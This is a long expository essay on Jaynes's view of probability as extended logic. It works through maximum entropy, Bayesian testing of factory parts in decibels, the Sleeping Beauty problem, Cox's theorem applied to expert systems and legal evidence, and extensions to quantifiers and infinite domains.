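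Zabell reports that John Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule. Their favourite target was Laplace's calculation for the sunrise. Counting 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 days, Laplace put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands the mechanics behind day and night, but his critics tended to leave this out. Jaynes later made the same point against Carnap. The rule gives the right answer for a reasoner who has a record of successes, assumes that the tendency to succeed is fixed but unknown, and knows nothing about astronomy.

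Norton points out that Laplace had to assume, among other things, that the sunrises are independent of one another. They are independent only given the tendency. If they were independent without that condition, past sunrises would not change the probability of tomorrow's, as under c†.

Giving the tendencies equal weights raises the problem of the two lists again. Nothing forces a premise to space the possible tendencies evenly from 0 to 1. If the robot's premise allowed only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, one black raven would raise the probability of the next from 0.5 to about 0.513 instead of 5/6. Whoever writes the premise therefore decides how fast the robot learns. Jaynes would say this is right, provided the writer has reasons for the list. A person who has never thought about the tendencies of ravens may have none, and then the wine and water problem returns, because values evenly spaced for the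 tendency are unevenly spaced for its square or its odds.

### A die with a known average

Some information doesn't come as a list of cases. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) calls information testable if, for any proposed probability distribution, one can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, and so is a statement about the quantity's average. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100" isn't testable, though it might be relevant to someone who respects Jones's judgement.

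Usually many distributions agree with the information. Jaynes chooses the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and greatest when all n outcomes are equally probable. If the premise only lists the outcomes, maximum entropy gives each of them probability 1/n, as the principle of indifference does. If the premise also gives an average, it spreads the probabilities as evenly as that average allows. Jaynes describes the result as the distribution that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity.

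Jaynes's best-known example comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces it. A die has been tossed many times, and we are told only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average about 3.5. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. When the only constraint is on the average, the maximum-entropy distribution is always exponential, so the probability changes by a fixed factor from each face to the next. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.45.

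Counting gives nearly the same numbers. We list all possible records of N tosses, give them equal weight, and keep only those that average exactly 4.5. For N = 4, this leaves the 80 records in which the spots add up to 18. The last column shows the probability of each face on any one toss in such a record.

| Face | Maximum entropy | Four tosses with a total of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 3/80 ≈ 0.038 |
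| 2 | 0.079 | 6/80 = 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 10/80 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 15/80 ≈ 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 21/80 ≈ 0.263 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 25/80 ≈ 0.313 |

As N grows, the last column approaches the middle one, so maximum entropy has a sound basis in counting for questions about a toss in the record.

Jaynes, however, asked about the next toss, and the main objection applies there. The premise behind the table connects the tosses only through the total of the record. A toss outside the record therefore has a probability of 1/6 for every face, whatever the average was, just as the probability for Carnap's next raven stays at 1/2. Maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 0.347 only because it treats the average of past tosses as the expected value of the next one. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates* points out that the two needn't be equal, and asks why one shouldn't start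 with a distribution over sequences of results and apply Bayes' theorem.

A robot can do that if its premise includes a latent variable for how the die is loaded, but this changes the answer. The discussion under *Putting in the numbers*, another LessWrong post, uses a simpler die that shows 1, 2 or 3 and averages 5/2. If all loadings with this expected value are equally probable, the faces have probabilities 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Maximum entropy gives similar values, about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. But for Jaynes's own die, Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, found that the Bayesian solutions "depart radically" from maximum entropy, and considered them much more probable.

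That last judgement depends on the weights Frieden gave the possible loadings, so it doesn't show that Jaynes miscalculated. A defender of maximum entropy in the same LessWrong discussion replied that the method fits a different physical process, in which someone generates many sets of rolls and keeps only those with the right average. This is the process behind the table. But someone told that a die has averaged 4.5 will usually suspect that it is loaded, and Jaynes's wording, which allows the average "and nothing else", leaves out whether the tosses share a cause.

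## How is a problem with incomplete information worked out?

Someone has to decide whether the tosses of a die share a cause, and that decision belongs in the premise. Once the premise is complete, Jaynes's robot can follow the same steps for every problem:

1. Name the propositions: the query, the evidence, and whatever connects them.
2. Write the premise, including how the evidence came about.
3. Assign starting probabilities.
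4. Condition on the evidence.
5. Add up the probabilities over anything the query doesn't ask about.

### Testing a batch of parts

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, Jaynes works through an example from a factory. Eleven machines make the same part. Ten of them make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. Each machine's output is in its own unlabelled box. An inspector picks a box, tests some of the parts, and wants to know whether they came from the eleventh machine.

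Let A be "the box came from the bad machine" and B be "the box came from one of the other ten". The premise X implies that exactly one of these is true. It gives no reason to favor any box over another, so P(A | X) is 1/11 and the odds on A are 1 to 10.

For the fourth step, Jaynes divides Bayes' theorem for A by Bayes' theorem for ¬A. The overall probability of the evidence D cancels, which leaves a simple rule for the odds O:

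O(A | D ∧ X) = O(A | X) · P(D | A ∧ X) / P(D | ¬A ∧ X)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 for a defective part and (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5 for a good one. Each defective part doubles the odds on the bad machine, and each good part lowers them by a fifth. These factors stay the same from draw to draw if the box is so large that removing a few parts hardly changes the proportion of defective ones.

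If five of the first twelve parts are defective, the odds on A become 1/10 × 2⁵ × (4/5)⁷, or about 0.67, so the probability of A rises from 0.09 to 0.40.

The fifth step is needed if the inspector asks a different question, such as whether the next part will be defective. The answer depends on the machine, which the inspector still doesn't know, so the robot adds up both cases: 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.60 × 1/6 ≈ 0.23.

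The same step works when the defect rate could be any number from 0 to 1. Jaynes imagines an operator who must readjust a machine if its rate is above 0.1 but doesn't otherwise care what the rate is. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter. If all rates start out equally probable and the first twenty parts are good, adding up the probabilities of all rates above 0.1 gives a probability of 0.9²¹, or about 0.11, that the machine needs readjusting.

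To decide what to do with the box, the inspector needs a rule as well as these probabilities. Jaynes suggests rejecting the box once A is more probable than B, accepting it once B has a probability of at least 95%, and testing another part otherwise. But he stresses that the right limits depend on the cost of further tests and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Evidence in decibels

Multiplying odds is awkward to do in one's head. In *Testing binary hypotheses with binary data*, section 4.2 of his book, Jaynes therefore takes logarithms and defines the evidence for A as

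e(A | X) = 10 log₁₀ O(A | X)

He measures it in decibels (db), the unit engineers use for the loudness of sounds.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 db | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| 0 db | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 db | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 db | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 db | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 30 db | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 40 db | 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

The inspector can now add instead of multiply. The evidence for the bad machine starts at −10 db, rises by about 3 db with each defective part, and falls by about 1 db with each good one. Five defective parts and seven good ones bring it to −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 db, which again means a probability of about 0.4. If roughly a quarter of the parts (24.35%) are defective, the gains and losses cancel, and even a long test won't favour either hypothesis.

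The scale also makes probabilities near certainty easier to compare. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999, but these are about 30 and 40 db, and moving from one to the other takes as much evidence as moving from 0 to 10 db. Jaynes suggests that 1 db is about the smallest change in plausibility that people can notice, though he bases this on introspection, not experiments. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had used the same quantity in secret codebreaking from 1941, and Turing named its unit the "deciban".

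### The hypothesis nobody listed

Suppose the inspector tests fifty parts and all of them are defective. The evidence for A is then −10 + 150 = 140 db, so the robot gives odds of 10¹⁴ to 1 that the box came from a machine that makes one defective part in three. No sensible inspector would believe this, but the robot has calculated correctly. Fifty defective parts in a row are far more probable from this machine than from any of the other ten, and the premise allows no other source for the box.

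To make the robot more sceptical, Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, C, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the parts are defective. He gives it a prior probability of one in a million, which is −60 db. The table shows what happens if every part tested is defective.

| Defective parts in a row | A: 1/3 defective | B: 1/6 defective | C: 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.000001 |
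| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | 0.99 |

At first C is so improbable that the robot is in effect comparing A with B, and each defective part raises the evidence for A by 3 db. But each one also raises the evidence for C relative to A by 4.7 db. The probability of A peaks after seven parts, and after eleven C is more probable than A and B together. An inspector who had planned to stop once the evidence for A reached 6 db would have stopped after six parts, before the probability of A began to fall.

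With three hypotheses, a defective part no longer adds a fixed amount of evidence for A. The amount depends on which rival hypothesis is most probable at the time, and so on which parts the inspector has already drawn.

In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, Jaynes compares hypothesis C to a fire extinguisher, which stays out of the way until someone needs it. One good part lowers the evidence for C by 18 db relative to A, and four defective parts are needed to offset that. In a long test, C ends up more plausible than A only if more than about 79% of the parts are defective.

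So C protects the robot against only one kind of surprise. Suppose the machine makes 50% defective parts, and the inspector finds 50 among the first 100. The evidence for A rises to 92 db, and the robot is again almost certain of a false hypothesis. Adding the hypothesis that half the parts are defective, also with a prior probability of one in a million, would correct this, but only after about 194 parts. The delay seems reasonable, because finding half the parts defective is much less surprising than finding an unbroken run of defective parts.

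Conditioning can only redistribute probability among the possibilities that the premise allows. So if the premise omits a serious rival, a posterior probability of 0.99 doesn't mean that a hypothesis is probably true. The robot can't easily detect the omission from the data being improbable, because even an ordinary result, such as eight defective parts among fifty in one particular order, has a probability below one in a billion on the original premise. Low probability becomes a reason for suspicion only when someone thinks of a hypothesis that would make the data much more probable.

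Jaynes considers giving the robot a different premise, that an unreliable person *said* the defect rate was one in three or one in six. But for most purposes he prefers a robot that believes what it is told, because one that became sceptical on its own might reject a startling fact that was true and important. The users of the trusting robot have to supply any doubts themselves, and they can do this only for errors they have thought of.

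### Sleeping Beauty

In other problems, people disagree about the first step, which is naming the propositions. The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters explain the rules to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. On Tuesday they toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again. If it lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday, when the experiment ends. Nothing she sees on waking reveals the day. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes during the experiment?

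"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" answer 1/3, usually arguing that three possibilities are equally probable: "heads and today is Monday", "tails and today is Monday" and "tails and today is Tuesday".

Van Horn objects to these possibilities in a 2018 LessWrong post, *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*. "Today is Monday" is true on one day and false on the next, so it isn't a proposition of classical logic, and a theory that extends classical logic can't give it a probability. The last two possibilities also aren't mutually exclusive, since Beauty wakes on both days after tails. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, another forum post, makes the same point about exclusivity and rejects models that treat the current awakening as randomly drawn.

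Van Horn replaces "today" with propositions about named days. His solution builds on work by the statistician Radford Neal, who recommends conditioning on everything one knows, even details that seem irrelevant. When Beauty wakes, she notices many such details, like a fly crawling up the wall or her own heartbeat. If y stands for all of these details together, she then knows the proposition E, "Beauty experiences y on Monday or Beauty experiences y on Tuesday", which has the same truth value all week.

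Let ε be the probability that a given awakening has exactly the details y, and suppose the details on the two days are independent.

1. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once, so P(E | heads ∧ X) = ε.
2. If it lands tails, she has two chances to experience y. By the rule for "or", P(E | tails ∧ X) = ε + ε − ε² = 2ε − ε².
3. Heads and tails have equal prior probabilities, so Bayes' theorem gives

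P(heads | E ∧ X) = ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε)

For a human being, ε is tiny because no two mornings are alike in every detail, so the answer is barely above 1/3. Van Horn concludes that the thirders are almost right but for bad reasons, and that the halfers reason validly but leave out relevant information.

The answer changes if Beauty is a computer program that receives only one random bit each time she wakes. Suppose she receives a 0. The table lists the four equally probable pairs of bits prepared for the two days. If the coin lands heads, she never sees the second bit.

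| Monday's bit, Tuesday's bit | Does she see a 0 after heads? | Does she see a 0 after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | no |

She sees a 0 in five of the eight cases, and the coin landed heads in two of those five, so the probability of heads is 2/5. The formula gives the same result for ε = 1/2. If the experimenters made both awakenings identical, the answer would be 1/2. If they made the awakenings always differ, for example by placing a white marble beside her bed on one day and a black one on the other, it would be exactly 1/3.

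A commenter was suspicious of the one-bit case because a 1 would also have lowered the probability of heads to 2/5, so it seemed that Beauty should lower it before she sees the bit. Van Horn replied that this reasoning requires mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. "She sees a 0 at some point" and "she sees a 1 at some point" can both be true after tails, and each has probability 5/8, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. His calculation is therefore consistent, although it is still odd that Beauty can predict how her opinion will change.

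Another objection is that Beauty doesn't learn E. Suppose a family has two children. If you learn that at least one was born on a Tuesday, the probability that both were is 1/13. If someone picks a child at random and tells you that child was born on a Tuesday, the probability is 1/7. The commenter compared Beauty's situation to the second case. She would then learn that an awakening picked at random has the details y, which is equally probable after heads and after tails, so the answer would again be 1/2. Van Horn answered that nobody in the story picks an awakening at random, and that the objection reintroduces "today" under another name.

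Other readers defended the use of "today". They argued that if Beauty gets a cookie on Monday and ice cream on Tuesday, she can surely wonder whether she is about to get a cookie. One reader argued that logic can handle "today" as long as the word keeps the same meaning throughout a piece of reasoning. Van Horn replied that the problem spans several days, so its propositions should mean the same thing to everyone on every day. He could describe the day indirectly, as the one on which Beauty's memories are exactly y, but this doesn't identify a single day if both awakenings are alike. In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan and Mahtani (2013) reach 1/3 differently, by generalising the rule for updating probabilities.

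Bets don't settle the question either. Suppose each time Beauty wakes she can accept a bet that pays her $2 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average gain of 50 cents. A halfer who considers each bet separately expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. Van Horn says this shows only that the halfer has used the wrong decision rule, because Beauty will make the same choice on both days. In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, he argues that the usual betting arguments on both sides get the payoffs wrong. Neal commented that he was less dismissive of such arguments, and one reader thought something must be wrong with a probability that needs special rules for betting.

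The two sides disagree about which proposition describes Beauty's evidence, not about the arithmetic, and the product and sum rules don't determine which description is right. Anyone who accepts both Van Horn's restriction to classical propositions and his description of the evidence must also accept 1/(3 − ε).

### Comparing methods for expert systems

The same division between setting up a problem and calculating the answer appears in early work on artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, researchers building expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement, disagreed about how these should handle uncertainty. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, used Cox's theorem to compare the proposed methods, restating its assumptions as seven properties. Most are already familiar, including the functions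 for "and" and "not", which they call hypothetical conditioning and complementarity. Two others are clarity, which requires propositions to be well defined, and completeness, which requires that every well-defined proposition can have a degree of belief.

Since the seven together lead to probability, any rival system has to change at least one of them. The table shows where Horvitz and his colleagues located the main difference for each system.

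| System | Main difference from probability | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logic for vague events | Weakens clarity | Generalisation |
| Fuzzy logic that uses the minimum for "and" | Replaces hypothetical conditioning | Substitution |
| Shafer's belief functions | Weaken completeness | Generalisation |
| Certainty factors in MYCIN | Definition and combining rule conflict | Self-inconsistency |

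As in the earlier example of the neighbour's report, they say Shafer uses pairs of numbers because he lets a reasoner decline to assign some degrees of belief.

The certainty factors used in MYCIN, a medical expert system, are an actual example of inconsistency. If evidence raises the probability of a diagnosis from p to q, its certainty factor is defined as (q − p)/(1 − p). The program combined two positive factors x and y into x + y − xy. Suppose a diagnosis has a probability of 0.5, and either of two symptoms would raise it to 0.75. Each symptom then has a factor of 0.5, and the program combines them into 0.75. But if the symptoms are independent both when the diagnosis is right and when it is wrong, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8 under the definition. Horvitz and colleagues demonstrate the conflict in another way, by showing that the order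 of the evidence matters under the definition but not under the combining rule.

Only this last verdict is a refutation. For the other systems, the comparison identifies the assumption their supporters need to argue about, and someone with a good reason to weaken completeness can still do so. Horvitz and his colleagues also divide reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, assigning initial beliefs, and working out what follows. Cox's theorem covers only the last part, which they considered relatively well developed. They reported continuing debate about whether an axiomatic theory of problem formulation was possible.

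### Explanations and probabilities in court

Legal scholars disagree about whether probability theory describes how courts weigh evidence or how they should. Allen and Pardo (2023) argue in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* that judges and juries compare competing explanations of what happened. On their account, the more plausible explanation wins in a civil case. In a criminal case, there is reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defendant has one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's. They think their theory is replacing the probabilistic one, and they count sixteen of twenty invited commentators as more or less agreeing that it is.

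Their article replies to *Evidence, probability and relative plausibility* (Aitken, Taroni and Bozza, 2022), which argues that a probabilistic approach can answer such criticisms. Others deny that there is a conflict. *It's all relative* (Gelbach, 2019) finds the theory attractive as a description of what courts do and consistent with the main probabilistic accounts.

In *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, Lazic (2026) uses Cox's theorem to argue for this compatibility. Lazic distinguishes the task a system performs from the procedure it uses. Sorting numbers is a task, and the slowness of one sorting procedure doesn't show that a system isn't sorting. Similarly, comparing the two explanations is the court's task, and probability theory provides a procedure for it. If degrees of plausibility meet Cox's conditions, the relative plausibility of the two explanations is their posterior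 odds, calculated as in the test of the box of parts.

This answers some of the objections that Lazic attributes to Allen and Pardo. One is that jurors consider the evidence as a whole, but the product rule doesn't require them to assess each item separately. Two witnesses who independently tell the same strange story can be more convincing together than their separate statements would suggest, and a joint likelihood ratio reflects this.

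The argument is weaker against the complaint that the numbers are made up. Lazic treats the use of real numbers as a convenient way to represent an ordering. But it is a substantive assumption in Cox's theorem, and a juror who can't say how much more plausible one story is than another may reject it. Allen and Pardo also describe their theory, relative plausibility, as an explanation of the whole process of proof, from the form of the evidence to the structure of trials. They say it might still be the best explanation of that process even if Aitken and his colleagues were right about everything.

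Lazic suggests allowing for missing evidence, such as a murder victim's body, by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This doesn't fit Cox's theorem, because the product rule doesn't permit the adjustment. Jaynes's robot would instead treat "nobody has found a body" as evidence and include the possibility that the victim is alive.

A comparison of two explanations can easily leave out a third possibility, as the conjunction problem shows. Suppose a plaintiff has to establish two independent claims, each with a probability of 0.7. Each claim passes a threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. Lazic replies that the law requires only that each claim meet the standard, and that the paradox disappears when odds are used, since (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. But 5.4 is the ratio of the probability that both claims are true (0.49)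 to the probability that both are false (0.09). It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one claim is true, in which case the plaintiff should also lose. With that possibility included, the odds are 0.49 to 0.51, slightly against the plaintiff.

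## Does the extension reach quantifiers and infinite domains?

Propositional logic treats every basic proposition as a unit without parts. It therefore represents "All men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated letters, and the first two don't entail the third. Predicate logic makes the argument valid by representing the parts of each proposition, using names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The first premise becomes ∀x (man(x) → mortal(x)). Since this applies to every x, it applies to Socrates, and together with man(Socrates) it entails mortal(Socrates).

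Quantifiers can also be nested, and then their order matters. Let L(x, y) mean "x likes y". The sentence ∀x ∃y L(x, y) means that everyone likes someone, perhaps a different person for each of them. With the quantifiers reversed, ∃y ∀x L(x, y) means that there is at least one person whom everyone likes.

Jaynes does not go this far. In section 1.6, after showing that "and" and "not" can express every truth table, he writes that this is "as far as we need go for our purposes". In his preface, he dismisses the "stilted jargon" of logicians and expects no gain in clarity from asking "What do you mean by 'exists'?"

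### Chapman's objection

David Chapman argues in *probability theory does not extend logic* that probability theory extends propositional logic but no stronger logic. He says Boole already knew this much and Cox was explicit about dealing only with propositions, and he blames Jaynes for the broader claim. According to Chapman, logicians extended Aristotle's logic both by adding truth values and by nesting quantifiers. He agrees with Jaynes that the extra truth values were irrelevant to Jaynes's project, but says Jaynes mistakenly thought that setting them aside also dealt with the quantifiers.

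Chapman's examples use imaginary monsters. A statistician might write P(boojum | snark) = 0.4 to express that a snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum. But "snark" is a category, not a proposition, and nothing in the formula requires the snark and the boojum to be the same creature. A reader who learned that Carlotta is a snark could conclude that Edward has a 40% chance of being a boojum. A quantifier prevents this:

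∀x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4

People usually supply the missing "it" without noticing, but this is harder when several objects are involved. If grues are monsters that live in caves, P(grue | cave) = 0.7 can't mean that a cave has a 70% chance of being a grue. Chapman's full version uses separate variables for a person, the cave the person is in, and a grue nearby. He argues that the formula is mostly predicate logic. Probability theory treats the expression on each side of the bar only as a name for an event.

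Someone may also be unsure whether a generalisation about snarks is true, and want to give it a probability after meeting Edward. If G stands for the quantified formula above, Chapman's example amounts to this:

P(G | Edward is a snark and a boojum) = 0.8

G itself contains a probability, so there is now a probability inside a quantifier inside another probability. Chapman asks what this implies for a particular snark, what is true in the remaining 20% of cases, and whether a value of 0.400001 would make the generalisation false. His last example is the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and the same probability that Harold is, but Arthur and Harold are almost certainly different animals. This evidence should weaken the general belief, but Chapman holds that probability theory does not cover reasoning from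 cases to generalisations.

### Quantifiers in a finite domain

If there are finitely many individuals and each has a name, the quantifiers are only abbreviations. "Everyone is asleep" is then a conjunction with one part for each person, and "someone is asleep" is a disjunction. Van Horn describes a general procedure that replaces each quantified formula with the conjunction or disjunction of its instances, and each statement that two names refer to the same individual with a true or a false formula. The race between Anna, Ben and Clara already relied on this. Its third axiom, that if x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z, stands for 27 propositional conditionals.

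Nested quantifiers cause no trouble either. Suppose the robot knows nothing about who likes whom in a group of three, including who likes themselves. Nine letters give 512 truth assignments. Each person has eight possible patterns of liking, and seven of them include at least one person, so everyone likes someone in 7³ = 343 assignments. By a similar count, 169 assignments include a person whom everyone likes.

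| People in the group | Everyone likes someone | Someone is liked by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Jaynes's robot can reason about relationships in a finite domain, and Cox's and Van Horn's theorems apply there without change. Chapman is therefore wrong if he means that it can't reason about relationships at all. But the formulas become long, since a two-place relation among a million people needs a trillion propositional letters, and the premise has to include a name for everyone who might exist.

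### Three ways to answer Chapman

Van Horn responded to *probability theory does not extend logic* in July 2017 and agreed with its main point, that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic. He thought that Jaynes, who wasn't versed in mathematical logic, had failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn instead uses predicate logic to build mathematical models and work out their properties. In the race, for instance, quantified axioms define what an ordering is, and the robot then calculates with their propositional version. This leaves Jaynes's applications intact. But Jaynes claimed to have the rules for inference "of any kind", and working out the properties of a model is also inference.

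Blais concedes less. *Probability Does Extend Logic* points out that Jaynes always writes background information to the right of the conditioning bar, and argues that this information settles what "snark" or "cave" refers to. On this view, predicate logic only abbreviates what English can express adequately. The background information is the right place for the interpretation, but a single letter for "everything we know" doesn't state it. Jaynes's robot can use only what its premise contains, so someone still has to write down that the grue is near the person and the person is in the cave.

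Blais has a better answer to the example of the two fathers: treat the generalisation as one hypothesis among several and compare them. However, the rival that Blais proposes, "every vertebrate has either one or two fathers", follows from "every vertebrate has only one father", so it can never be the less probable of the two. "Some vertebrates have two fathers" is a genuine rival. Suppose it has a starting probability of 0.001 and that, if it were true, we would expect test results like Edward's one time in 100. Suppose also that, if every vertebrate had exactly one father, laboratory errors would produce such results one time in 10,000. Bayes' theorem then raises the rival's probability to about 0.09. Probability theory can therefore handle reasoning from a case to a generalisation, provided that the premise lists the generalisation and gives it a starting probability.

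To interpret formulas that mix quantifiers and probabilities, we can describe each possible world by a table with a row for each monster and a column for each property, plus further tables for relations. The robot's probabilities are weights on these worlds. Then ∀x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4 means that, for each monster, the worlds where it is both a snark and a boojum have 40% of the weight of the worlds where it is a snark. This is a fact about the robot's own weights, so the robot has no reason to be unsure of it.

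We can express doubt about the generalisation by treating the inner probability as an unknown tendency, a latent variable like the one that connected the ravens. Suppose the tendency of snarks to be boojums is either 0.4 or 0.8, and the robot starts with a probability of 8/9 for 0.4. When it learns that Edward is a snark and a boojum, that probability falls to 0.8, the value in Chapman's formula, and the probability of the other tendency rises to 0.2. The next snark is then a boojum with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. A tendency of 0.400001 would indeed make the statement false. If the tendency can take any value in a continuous range, the robot should assign a probability to a small interval instead of an exact number.

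This reading answers Chapman's questions about the snarks, but we had to choose it, because the formula doesn't show which kind of probability each P stands for. A general system needs a separate symbol for each kind. Halpern defined such a system in 1990, with one symbol for proportions of individuals and another for degrees of belief about worlds. Chapman's remark that nobody knows how to mix probabilities and quantifiers freely is therefore too strong as a claim about what such formulas mean. However, Martín Abadi and Halpern showed that no list of axioms is enough to prove all the valid formulas of such logics.

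### Probabilities for sentences about infinitely many things

With infinitely many individuals, "for all" no longer abbreviates a formula, because formulas are finite. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 how to give quantified sentences probabilities anyway:

1. Give every individual a name, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on.
2. Assign probabilities to all sentences without quantifiers. These are propositional, so the product and sum rules apply.
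3. Take the probability of ∀x A(x) to be the limit of P(A(a₁) ∧ … ∧ A(aₙ)) as n grows. For ∃x A(x), use "or" instead of "and".
4. For nested quantifiers, take one limit inside another.

The limit in step 3 always exists, since adding another condition to a conjunction can't make it more probable. Gaifman proved that the probabilities from step 2 determine those of all other sentences. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the construction to languages with infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions.

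Suppose again that each person likes any given person, themselves included, with probability 1/2, independently, but that there are now infinitely many people. The probability that each of the first n people likes someone among the first m is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ. For "everyone likes someone", m must go to infinity first, because each person may choose from the whole population. The limit is then 1 for every n, so the sentence has probability 1. If n goes to infinity first, the limit is 0 for every m, which gives the probability of a different sentence, that everyone likes at least one member of the same finite group. The order of the limits corresponds to the order of the quantifiers.

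Step 3 doesn't follow from Cox's rules alone. They require only that "all ravens are black" be no more probable than "the first n ravens are black", for every n. Even if each of these finite statements is certain, the rules allow the general statement to have probability 0, since there might be a white raven without a name. Gaifman's condition excludes this by treating the named individuals as all there are. It is a form of the continuity that Kolmogorov assumed as an axiom. Gaifman also assumed the rules of probability, whereas Cox derived them. Gaifman's construction therefore shows that probability can be extended to predicate logic, but not that every rational system of plausible reasoning must take this form.

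### Why evidence may never confirm a law

Gaifman's limit has the awkward consequence that scientific laws can have probability 0 in an infinite domain. If n ravens are independently black with probability 1/2, they are all black with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose instead that the robot learns from the ravens it observes, and starts by considering every frequency of black ravens from 0 to 1 equally probable. By Laplace's rule of succession, the first raven is black with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3 if the first was black, the third with probability 3/4 if the first two were, and so on. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/(n+1) that all n ravens are black. This shrinks much more slowly than 2⁻ⁿ, but both tend to 0 as n grows, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0 in either case.

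The law that all ravens are black starts with probability 0, and Bayes' theorem multiplies that starting probability, so no finite number of black ravens can raise it. The robot still makes sensible predictions. After m black ravens, it gives probability (m+1)/(m+k+1) that the next k are all black. After a million black ravens, it is almost certain that the next one will be black and gives a probability of about 1/2 that the next million all will be, but it still gives the law probability 0.

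Carnap's function c* has the same consequence, but he thought this was acceptable for science because an engineer needs to know that the laws of mechanics will hold for the next bridge, not for infinitely many. The physicist Harold Jeffreys disagreed, since scientists do come to accept general laws, and proposed giving a law a positive probability from the start. For example, suppose "all ravens are black" starts at 0.01, and the other 0.99 is spread evenly over the possible frequencies of black ravens. After m black ravens, the probability of the law is (m+1)/(m+100).

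| Black ravens seen, with no exceptions | Probability that all ravens are black |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 9,800 | 0.99 |

A single raven of another colour would reduce it to 0. The starting value of 0.01 has to come from the premise, and seemingly minor choices in the premise can determine whether the robot can ever accept a law. Under the earlier premise, which allowed only the tendencies 0, 1/2 and 1, the law starts at 1/3 however many ravens there are, because one of the three tendencies is 1. As the premise divides the range of tendencies more finely, the starting value approaches 0.

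A robot could in principle start with a probability above 0 for every sentence in its language that could be true, including every such law. The sentences can be put in a single infinite list. For each one that is true in some world, we choose one such world, and we give the chosen worlds the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But the order of the list is arbitrary, and it determines how much evidence each law needs.

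The limit also weakens Van Horn's requirement R4. For any finite number of ravens, "all ravens are black" must be strictly more plausible than a contradiction. With equal weights, both have plausibility 0 in the infinite case, so the theorem's guarantee of preserving every logical distinction holds only for finite problems.

### Jaynes's finite-sets policy

In section 2.5, Jaynes's rule for infinite problems is to calculate the answer for a finite set of propositions first, and only then let the number of propositions grow through a "well-defined and well-behaved limiting process". His reason is that the finite problem and the way the limit is taken may contain information that the infinite problem lacks.

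In the preface, Jaynes asks for the probability that an integer is even. If we take the positive integers in their usual order, the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. But we could list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one. This list still contains every positive integer, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/3. Other orders can give any limit between 0 and 1. Jaynes concludes that an infinite set has no properties in probability theory until someone specifies how it arises from finite ones.

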